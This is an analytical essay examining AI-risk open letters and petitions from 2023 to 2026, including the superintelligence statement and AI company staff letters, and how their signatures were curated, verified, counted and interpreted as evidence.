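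The first half is weaker than it looks. A company head may believe both that the danger is real and that closing one company would only hand its work to rivals. That excuse is convenient but not absurd, and signers of the pause letter offered a version of it when they hoped to give companies "cover" for slowing down together. The second half depends on how long preparation takes, because starting early on a slow and difficult problem makes sense even if other problems are more urgent today. Bill McKibben, a longtime climate campaigner, told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it "might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

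Hendrycks responded to the complaint about distraction by telling Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Few people would disagree in principle, but legislators have limited time, and critics claimed that extinction would crowd out privacy, labour and competition policy. The list of signatories cannot settle that claim, which depends on what governments did afterwards.

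### The experts who did not sign

In its press release, the Center said "a historic coalition of AI experts" was "establishing" extinction as one of the world's most important problems. The organisers approached or approved the signatories, so their support cannot establish that, or even show what most AI researchers think.

A week after the launch, Ng (2023) reported in *Existential Risk?* that Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, believed AI has "a large, quiet majority" of people who build useful software and do not share these fears. Hendrycks had told Roose almost the opposite, saying that "many people privately would express concerns" and that it was a misconception that there were only a handful of "doomers".

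Hendrycks and Manning were both making claims about people who had said nothing in public. The list settles only the narrower point in Hendrycks's favour, because a few hundred signers, about half of them AI scientists, are more than a handful. It is also compatible with the majority Manning claimed, which only surveys that include people who don't want to sign anything can test. If the Center had published the number of people it approached, readers could have calculated what share of them signed.

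Some dissenters belonged to the same institute as signers. Bengio, who founded Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, signed the statement, as did its chief executive, Valérie Pisano. Lajoie and Sridhar, both core members of Mila, argued against the warning in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema that opened by calling the rise of a murderous superintelligence "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

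Lazar and colleagues complained instead that the "AI power list" underrepresented people who had drawn attention to AI's harms to society for years with far less publicity. The Center had looked for variety, and its press release named ethicists, legal scholars, economists and physicists. But including more professions does not add a range of opinion if the signatories all fear extinction.

A curated list can get a skeptic to listen, as Ng's response shows. Ng, who has taught machine learning to millions of people online, wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he respected some of the people who disagreed with him, and he arranged to talk to several who might explain their reasoning. Thirty thousand strangers would probably not have had that effect on him, but Hinton and Bengio did, and they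 might have done so without the other signatories.

### Later curated lists

Organisers of later statements still selected their signers, but changed who they selected and what they asked for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Its organisers announced more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, counted separately. Nine of the individuals were former heads of state or ministers. The campaign later raised these figures on its website to more than 300 people, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers, and also listed 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

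Former ministers are a sensible choice for a proposal addressed to governments because they know what a treaty involves. The organisers still decide who counts as "prominent", as the Center decided who counted as "notable". CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry alongside Hinton and Bengio.

The red lines are also a rough test of Meyer's suspicion that company heads liked the 2023 sentence because it required nothing of them. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not joined the new call when eWeek covered it in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and eWeek thought the demand for binding rules was the crucial difference. Meyer would have predicted their absence, though again it does not show whether anyone asked them to sign. Less senior people in the industry did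 sign, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also signed the 2023 sentence.

ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI, sought signatures from politicians. Its British statement cites the 2023 warning and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had backed it, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. When signatories are selected by public office, anyone can check that a person is a member of parliament and ask their office whether they signed. Because every legislature publishes its membership, anyone can also work out what share of it has signed. However, such a list lacks expertise. A backbencher's signature shows that a legislator is willing to be associated with the cause, which a campaign for new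 laws needs, but it is little evidence of whether the technical argument is right.

The subject changed again in July 2026, to the economic effects of advanced AI. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), a law firm's summary of the statement of that name, reports that more than 200 economists, AI researchers, technology executives and Nobel laureates signed a short warning. It urged governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Economists are the relevant experts on jobs and growth, so a professor's standing as an expert can differ from one list to the next. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, for example, signed the 2023 sentence as an "Other Notable Figure" and the 2026 statement as an economist who studies its subject.

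Industry figures also returned, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. An appeal to prepare for AI restricts AI developers much less than a treaty would. Korinek sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which is not apparent from his university title.

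## Prominent names and public signatures on the 2025 superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that combined both 2023 designs. The institute had privately recruited several hundred prominent signatories, much as the Center for AI Safety had done, and then let anyone sign. The 30-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

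AFP reported more than 700 signatories when the statement launched, and other reports that day said more than 800. The Future of Life Institute dates the statement 22 September in its index of open letters, so recruiting them may have taken about a month.

The statement's page opened with ten names, which the blogger Zvi recorded in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They were, in order, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley. Only three of the ten are AI scientists, compared with about half of the first hundred people on the Center for AI Safety's page.

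CBS News called the 2025 superintelligence statement a letter in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, while Combs (2025) called it a petition in *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition to prohibit AI*. Either word fits because the statement has both a list of prominent signatories and signatures from the public.

### Two ways for the public to sign

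The public could sign on the statement's website or through a petition by the campaign group Ekō, which used the same text. On its own site, the institute promises the same checks it applies to its other letters, including email confirmation and staff review.

Ekō's petition seems to have suited people who wanted to support the statement without appearing on a public list. On launch day, the forum user plex suspected that Ekō's version involved less checking and guessed that it protected privacy better. Greg Colbourn, another user, replied the next day that the institute's version was for "people who want their name to be public". Both users were giving their own impressions, and neither organisation had announced such rules.

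Organisers may know the names of signers who are anonymous to readers. Ekō asks signers of its 2026 petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, which repeats the superintelligence demand in a longer declaration, for an email address, a full name and a country. If the 2025 form was similar, Ekō had names it did not display and could at least have looked for duplicates, which readers could not do. The institute's promise also covers only "published" signatures, not those of people it counts but does not list. Beside its total, the institute gives the number of signatures from Ekō but does not explain how anyone checked them.

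On the one occasion when the institute gave separate figures, Ekō signatures made up 5,000 of the 71,390 total, or 7 percent. Distrusting all of them would not be a reason to accept or reject the other 66,390.

The prominent signers also helped to recruit the public. A sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, supplies ready-made posts inviting people to "join top AI experts, scientists, leaders & creatives". One post tags the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and asks readers to join him. The kit also includes a template for organisations that sign to add their logo. This is sensible campaigning, but it means that the two groups of signatures are not independent evidence. Some people will have signed because they had thought about superintelligence and others because they like Gordon-Levitt, and the count includes both without distinguishing them.

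### When each total was current

The number of signatures grew so fast that a total means little without a date, and a total may already have been out of date when it was quoted. The Future of Life Institute announced most of the totals, in posts and in two newsletters: *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from the end of October, and *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), from about the start of December. The Center for AI Safety gave another total in its newsletter.

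| When the figure was current | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | more than 700 | Space Daily |
| Later on 22 October | more than 1,500 | Combs |
| 22 October, by 6:10 p.m. | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| 27 October at the latest | 32,214 | Zvi |
| Probably late October | more than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
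| About 1 December | more than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| 12 February 2026 at the latest | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| Unknown; on display on 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

By the first evening, the launch signatories made up at most about one in twenty of those who had signed. Signing later slowed sharply, from about 55,000 new signatures in November to about 14,000 between the start of December and the latest date on which the total could have first reached 134,015.

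The Future of Life Institute's index still showed exactly 134,015 on 17 June, four months after that figure first appeared there. A petition this large should gain or lose some signatures in four months, so staff had probably stopped updating the number, which may never have been a live count.

The 71,390 on the statement's own page in July is harder to date. It may have been left over from the previous November. The total must have passed 71,390 on the way up, and at that month's average of about 1,800 signatures a day, it would have done so in the first week. The round 5,000 for Ekō also looks more like a number someone typed in than the output of a counter. Alternatively, the total may have fallen steeply because the institute deleted unconfirmed signatures or changed its rules.

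The pause letter's totals make this explanation more plausible. The same index listed 31,810 signatures for that letter on 12 February 2026, and a copy of the letter's own page from 23 February showed 33,705. Because the lower figure was recorded first, the institute may update its pages at different times and need not have deleted anyone.

A writer can defensibly cite the institute's report of more than 120,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement about six weeks after launch, and the 134,015 it later displayed. Claiming that support has since halved would require a dated count from the institute and an explanation of what that count includes.

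### Breadth by choice

In its launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's main claim was the breadth of the signers' backgrounds. Its website now dates the release to March 2026. The institute groups the signers by background, listing national security figures, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, artists, "business trailblazers", Nobel laureates and "digital safety advocates" (Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan). It also notes that Mullen was the country's top military officer under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

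The institute chose some of these people for the audiences they could reach. CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement while Trump's own staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Max Tegmark told CBS that earlier arguments about AI had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream".

Names chosen for variety are somewhat informative because they show that the organisers could find a willing person in each camp, though not how common the view is there. Bannon and Rice each accepted some disapproval by appearing near the other, since his followers dislike her and her colleagues dislike him. If opposition to superintelligence had been embarrassing among Trump's supporters, Bannon would have had a good reason to refuse. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence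 ban* described the signers as coming "from across the political and cultural spectrum".

The breadth is also uneven. The religious leaders in the release are two American evangelicals and a Catholic priest, so it shows agreement between Christian denominations better than agreement between faiths. The release also announces five Nobel laureates, and it seems to reach that number by adding Hinton to Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoğlu and Beatrice Fihn. Only Hinton's prize was for work on AI. Wilczek won his for particle physics and Mather for cosmology, while Acemoğlu is an economist who has written a great deal about automation. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize, but the prize went to the campaign and not to her.

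In a dispute about AI, people who disagree about AI matter more as opponents than people who disagree about politics. Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed the 2023 extinction statement, though they disagree about whether anyone should be building such systems at all. The superintelligence statement brought together people who disagree about taxes and immigration but mostly had not been on opposite sides about AI. The institute gained a wider political range but gave up much of the support from company heads that had made the earlier list surprising.

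The signature count is much weaker evidence of breadth than the chosen names, because it doesn't record anyone's party, religion or job. A total of 134,015 could include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, or almost no Republicans. Given the wide press coverage of the launch, many signers almost certainly came from outside the institute's existing supporters, but the count doesn't establish this. The institute's October newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures and went to more than 60,000 subscribers, who could in principle have supplied nearly all of them.

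The Center for AI Safety wrote that the breadth of the signers "demonstrates that opinions are changing", but a list from a single moment cannot show a change. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak had all signed the pause letter two and a half years earlier. Bannon and Beck were new to these lists, but they may have held the same view for years before anyone invited them to sign.

### Why the institute also ran a poll

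On the same day, the institute released a national poll of Americans, in which about two-thirds of respondents said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is safe or should never be developed. The institute had reason to poll the public because the statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition, and signatures from prominent people and other supporters cannot show that the public objects.

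The poll also gave the institute a defense against the complaint that a duke, an admiral and some professors were speaking for everyone else. Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's executive director, said in the release that the companies had never asked humanity for permission. "We did," he added, "and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled only Americans, however, so the results cannot show what people in other countries think. Colbourn, the forum user, wrote that he imagined opinion elsewhere was similar, and he may be right.

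Tegmark said that Americans did not want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The poll is at least the right kind of evidence for the first claim. For the second, he had only a list of experts who had agreed to sign, so "some experts" would have been more accurate.

Colbourn also thought the signatures, unlike the poll, could be used to "mobilise a critical mass of that majority". Answering a poll takes little effort and doesn't commit the respondent to anything. Signatories do slightly more, since they have to find the website, give a name and confirm an email address, and the organisers can ask them for help again.

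### Celebrities and missing company heads

Prince Harry, Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am have no expertise in whether people can control a superintelligent machine, and their presence makes it easy to dismiss the list as a collection of celebrities. Their signatures are easier to defend here than on most petitions, because only one of the statement's two conditions is technical. Whether the public should have a say in a technology that might replace it is a question for citizens, and musicians and professors have equal standing to answer it. Celebrities add publicity on that point without pretending to be experts, but their signatures add no support to the claim that the danger is real. Readers still depend on Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their colleagues for that.

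A more serious problem is that some celebrities may have had a different technology in mind. In the release, Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and exists to sell advertising, and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. Such products would be harmful by almost any definition, but they are not machines that outperform everyone at nearly everything. The institute was not entirely consistent either, setting the threshold at "most cognitive tasks" in its release and "essentially all" in the introduction to the statement.

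Few leaders of AI companies signed. The institute's October newsletter lists the company executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang among the signatories and says that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, but the heads of those four companies had not. Tegmark told CBS that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers, without expecting them to sign. Their absence is therefore reasonable evidence that they did not want to endorse this text, but it is not evidence of their private views about the danger.

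Tegmark was sympathetic to the company heads, who he said were "stuck in this race to the bottom" and felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. He hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in, and a campaign with that aim can succeed without any company's signature. Critics could answer that the list lacked the people who know the systems in the most detail. Both points are fair, but the second is weaker because AI researchers did sign.

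The institute also used the industry's authority in another way. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* points out that the statement included comments from notable people in the AI industry who had not signed it. Quoting a company head's warning is legitimate, and it can embarrass someone who has since gone quiet, but it can also cause the same confusion as the pause letter's citations.

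### What would count as consensus

The statement does not specify how many scientists make a "broad scientific consensus", which disciplines count, or who decides whether the condition has been met. It also does not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a bare majority in one country or a large majority in most countries.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI earlier that year, made the best-known version of this objection. According to Zvi, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly and said that any policy implementing it "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a prohibition would fail unless it applied everywhere, and that enforcing it everywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House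 adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a goal before they agree on a method, because the declaration shows them how many others share the goal and gives them a reason to work out the details. Tegmark compared the statement to demands for a ban on child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He was right, but Tegmark was arguing that people may call for a prohibition before they know whether it would work. A signature can reasonably express the goal alone, though a government that wanted to act on 134,015 signatures would still have to address Ball's objection about enforcement.

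One exchange shows how hard it is to predict which wording will attract support. Ball said that the "until proven safe" part troubled him, and that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise to win over people like Ball.

The conditions helped unite signers who did not all want the same outcome. In the release, Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he expects to get there. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to try. Russell denied that the text was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the sharing kit calls for a ban and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. All of them could accept a conditional prohibition,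 because someone who wants to wait can expect the conditions to be met one day, while someone who wants to stop for good can expect that they never will be.

A commenter on Zvi's post suspected that the second group was right. The commenter asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and concluded that the text was an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. The question is a good one, but no leading researchers warned that those inventions might kill everyone. Zvi himself thought that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The statement does not define that level, and its more than 100,000 signatories did not have to specify one.

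## The 2026 statements open only to verified AI company staff

Company researchers signed the superintelligence statement alongside actors, politicians and tens of thousands of other people. In 2026, two other statements were open only to AI company staff: *We Will Not Be Divided*, a February letter to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, and *Pacing the Frontier*, a July request to the US government. Both let signers withhold their names from readers.

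### Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

The February letter grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not give way. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI over classified work. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, signers urged both companies to "stand together" and keep refusing the same two uses. The organisers said they worked for neither company and had no ties to any other AI company, political party or advocacy group.

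On the evening of 26 February, Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. By the time Engadget published its story, over 450 people had signed, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of all signers had withheld their names. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives a total of nearly a thousand.

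The organisers wrote that they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity". A Google engineer who would like the company to refuse a contract has reason to care what OpenAI's engineers think, because a company that refuses alone may lose the work to its rival. The engineer doesn't need their names, only a reliable count of signatories from each company. A false count would mislead the people the letter was for, so the organisers had more reason to verify signatures than the organisers of a mass petition do.

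Employee letters have influenced Google before. According to TechRadar, thousands of staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles restricting military uses of AI, though it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

The February letter had a more ambiguous result. In a memo that Friday, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But he may have decided this before he saw the letter, and OpenAI later made its own deal with the Pentagon. In April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), Google employees wrote again to their chief executive about negotiations with the Defense Department.

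### How to prove where someone works

Organisers of a staff letter have to verify that each signer works for the company without exposing signers to the employer. The realistic signing form in *We Will Be Divided*, a parody of the February letter, illustrates how they can do this, though it is not evidence of what the original letter's organisers did. The parody's invented signers work for the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril and are eager to give the Pentagon whatever it wants.

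A signer first chooses how to prove where they work. The quickest way is to sign in with a work account, so that the employer's login system confirms that the account exists. Alternatively, the organisers send a link to a work email address. Companies normally close accounts when people leave, so either method is good evidence that the signer works there now. Both are much stronger than the email checks on the pause letter, because a prankster cannot open a Google staff account.

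Both methods leave traces, however. The employer runs the login system and the mail server, and could use them to find out who signed, including people whose names are not published. The parody's form therefore lets people who would rather not use a work account send a photograph of a staff badge, send a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or find a co-signer to vouch for them. These routes leave the employer less evidence, but they also make it easier for an impostor to sign. Someone who left the company last year may still have a badge, and a co-signer's word is reliable only if the co-signer's own proof is.

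A person then has to check what the signer sent, since software cannot easily tell a genuine badge from a borrowed one. The parody promises to finish this review before publishing any signature. Reviewing signatures first would have kept Ja Rule off the pause letter. Finally, the organisers display either the signer's name and job or only the word "anonymous" and an employer.

If the organisers carry out every verification step, readers can be confident that each signer works for the company shown on the list, but not that they hold the job title they give.

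Readers also have to believe that somebody carried out the verification steps, since anyone can write that signatures were verified. The parody claims 1,800 signatories from Palantir, "all current employees", and gives the same assurance of verification that a serious letter would. News reports can make such an assurance sound firmer than it is. Axios attributed the claim that signatures were verified to the letter itself, whereas Engadget wrote that all the signers "are verified as current employees", without attributing the claim to anyone. Someone who read only Engadget's report might well think that a journalist had checked.

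### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

By July, staff of several AI companies had raised a different concern on the website of *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They add that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

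The statements do not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some headlines said they did. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

At least one prominent critic of the superintelligence statement, Dean Ball, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He had objected that nobody could enforce a prohibition without creating a dangerously powerful global body. By the time he signed, he had joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures. He said that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan how to carry one out "would be negligent". His new job may have influenced him, but his reason fits his earlier objection, since the signers were asking for the means of enforcement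 he had found missing.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI also contributed to the text, though reports differ on how official its role was. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published a few days later, he credits OpenAI researchers. Researchers can help a campaign in their own time, but if the company negotiated the wording, the signers were partly endorsing their employer's position.

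The organisers had gathered most of the signatures before publishing anything. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the launch-day total in its headline. The total reached 1,224 the next day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* recorded 1,293 on the morning of 30 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 on 2 August.

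The launch signatories made up 86 percent of the list five days after launch. On the superintelligence statement, launch signatories were at most 5 percent of the list by the first evening. Because only verified staff can sign a staff statement, publicity can add only colleagues who had not heard of it or had hesitated, not the hundred thousand strangers it can bring to an open petition. The staff statement's total is also easier to trust, because the reported figures rise steadily and are consistent with one another.

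### Who counts as an employee

The launch-day list copied by akrolsmir has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI made up 76 percent of the signers. The blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

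Even so, staff of companies that compete fiercely for customers and researchers had agreed on one text. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was striking because the industry has "many bitter rivalries and disagreements". Agreement across rival companies is more relevant than the political range of the superintelligence statement's signatories, because these companies would have to slow down together for any pacing scheme to work.

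The employees on this list hold a wide range of jobs. The most senior is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The list also includes a consultant, a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic, a content producer at Meta, and an engineer in Meta's virtual-reality division. Wojciech Zaremba gives his employer as the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit.

Citing the list as the testimony of more than a thousand AI researchers is an exaggeration, because the signers include people in other jobs, such as recruiting. They may all have met the organisers' rule, and they are free to give their views on AI. But readers cannot easily tell how many signers are researchers, because many list no job and many others call themselves "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost anything.

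The count of 867 named signers is also slightly high, because it includes some who appear under a single name, such as Shu or Jones, and one who appears as Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large social media following. Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

His remark is also some of the best public evidence about the organisers' checks, since they evidently knew who he was and chose to display something else. Colleagues also provide a partial check on a named list like this, because thousands of them can see it and any of them might recognise a name that does not belong. Reuters, Nolan and The Next Web all covered the launch without reporting an impostor, whereas false names appeared on the pause letter before its embargo lifted.

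### Inside knowledge and personal risk

Organisers lose many possible signatures by excluding everyone outside a few companies, but the people who do sign may know more than the public and may have something to lose.

The signers have inside knowledge about only part of the text. *Pacing the Frontier* includes a claim about what AI companies believe about their own research. Few people outside the companies can judge that claim, but a researcher who watches AI systems do a growing share of the work each month can judge it very well. The signers have much less of an advantage when they recommend that the US government support an international effort, which a diplomat or arms control expert would be better placed to judge.

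The argument from personal risk is that people rarely take risks to say things they do not believe. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about its technology and signing a letter carries no risk. Perhaps 80 percent of the worried employees sign, but so do 40 percent of the others, to please a colleague. Two-thirds of the signers are then worried. Now suppose signers could lose their jobs, so only 20 percent of the worried employees and 1 percent of the others sign. The list is less than a fifth as long, but 95 percent of the people on it are worried. A risky signature is therefore better evidence of conviction, and a short list can be more informative than a long one.

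Some employees have lost their jobs or been suspended for signing a statement, and that risk is strong evidence that the signers were serious. When staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency signed a letter of dissent, the agency put almost 150 of them on leave and investigated them. It later fired some and suspended many others, according to Bogardus (2026), in *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*.

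AI company staff have also spoken up without their employers' support. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 letter in which 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risk. Thirteen is far fewer than 1,134, but these signatories were criticising companies that had restricted what they could say.

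Signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* took a smaller risk, though not a trivial one. They were telling their managers to turn down a powerful customer while that customer was threatening a rival for doing the same. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* reports that after the Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic, dozens of scientists and researchers from Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They did so in a personal capacity, but an employee is more exposed in a brief in a lawsuit against the government than on a long web page. The letter had hundreds of signers and the brief had dozens of supporters, which is roughly what we would expect if greater risk deters signers, though the lawyers may also have invited only a few people.

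### When the employer agrees

The argument based on the personal risk of signing is much weaker for *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace the advance of AI. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, so they were unlikely to lose their jobs over it.

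If a company's leaders agree with a statement, the pressure might even reverse, so that staff sign because they fear seeming disloyal. The evidence suggests there was little such pressure, since by one rough count about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed on the first day. Some may not have seen the statement, but most evidently felt free not to sign it.

The timing of a signature also matters, because the risk a signer accepts depends on the trouble they expect when signing, even if none comes. OpenAI endorsed the statement only after its launch, so employees who had signed earlier may not have known that the company would. Many could have guessed, though, because OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed and colleagues had worked on the text. People who signed after the endorsements knew their employers' positions and therefore accepted the least risk.

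Meta's 62 signatures are probably the most informative. On launch day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and The Next Web mentions no endorsement from Meta. The staff who signed were contradicting his tone, if not any formal policy. Still, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice-president for AI research, Dawn Song, also signed.

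Signers can also lose support outside work. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, many of whose followers want AI development to go faster, wrote that signing would not "sit right with everyone" among them, and promised to fight against a permanent pause on AI. Losing followers is less serious than losing a salary, but someone who only wanted to please an employer would have had little reason to mention the followers' disapproval.

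Endorsements from employers make the signatures weaker evidence of courage, but they make the statement more useful by giving the public a written admission from two leading developers that the world may need to slow them down. A thousand employees signing against their employers' wishes could not have provided that admission. Campaigners can quote it if either company later fights a law that would make a slowdown possible.

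The endorsements may also have weakened the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". The statement opens with the claim that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", which he thought a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Soares assumed that communications teams had fought over every phrase. Zvi agreed that the opening was weak but thought that a direct call for the option to "stop" would have lost many signers.

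Zvi was probably right, and the signers' comments show how much their views differed. On launch day, 70 of them, about 6 percent, left a comment beside the list. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Readers of *Pacing the Frontier* could learn a little about the signers' views from these comments on the first day, whereas readers of the pause letter had to wait for a student survey to learn what some of its signers really thought. However, people with strong views are presumably more likely to comment.

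### Anonymous but verified

Anonymous signatures complicate the argument that an employee's signature is strong evidence because signing is risky. Employees may withhold their names because they fear their employer, but doing so also removes most of the risk. Only those who sign by name despite that fear provide the strong evidence described in the argument.

The share of anonymous signers may still be a rough sign of how dangerous the staff as a whole thought it was to sign. About half the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* had withheld their names when Engadget counted, compared with just under a quarter on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*. This fits the idea that people worry less when their employer approves. But some people dislike appearing on any public list, and the two groups of organisers may have presented the choice differently.

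Anonymity also stops colleagues from catching false entries. If organisers wrongly list an engineer by name, the engineer or a colleague may notice, but nobody can tell that an entry reading "Anonymous, Google" is false. Readers have to trust that the organisers checked each person, counted nobody twice and did not pad the total, because they cannot verify any of this from the page.

False anonymous signatures matter less when many signers are named. If all 267 anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were false, 867 named people would remain, and any sensible claim about the statement would still hold. The February letter had only about 225 named signers when Engadget counted. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter warning that Amazon's use of AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. The letter's signers were unnamed, so readers had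 to take the whole total on trust. Bloomberg took care to attribute the figure of "hundreds" of signers to the organisers when it covered the April letter at Google.

Organisers could reduce this dependence without revealing any signer's identity to an employer by letting a journalist or an auditor check a random sample of the anonymous signers in confidence. If 27 of the 267 anonymous signatures, or about one in ten, were false, a check of 30 would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. The signers would have to trust one more person with their names, and some might refuse, but readers would no longer depend entirely on the organisers.

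### Critics and lawmakers

*Pacing the Frontier* quickly drew criticism. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, but a weaker one to a research engineer who could resign but could not stop anything. The signers address this point in the text, arguing that no company can realistically slow down alone. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is a strong objection to a slowdown by the United States alone. The signers had asked for an international effort, though they did not explain how to persuade China to join.

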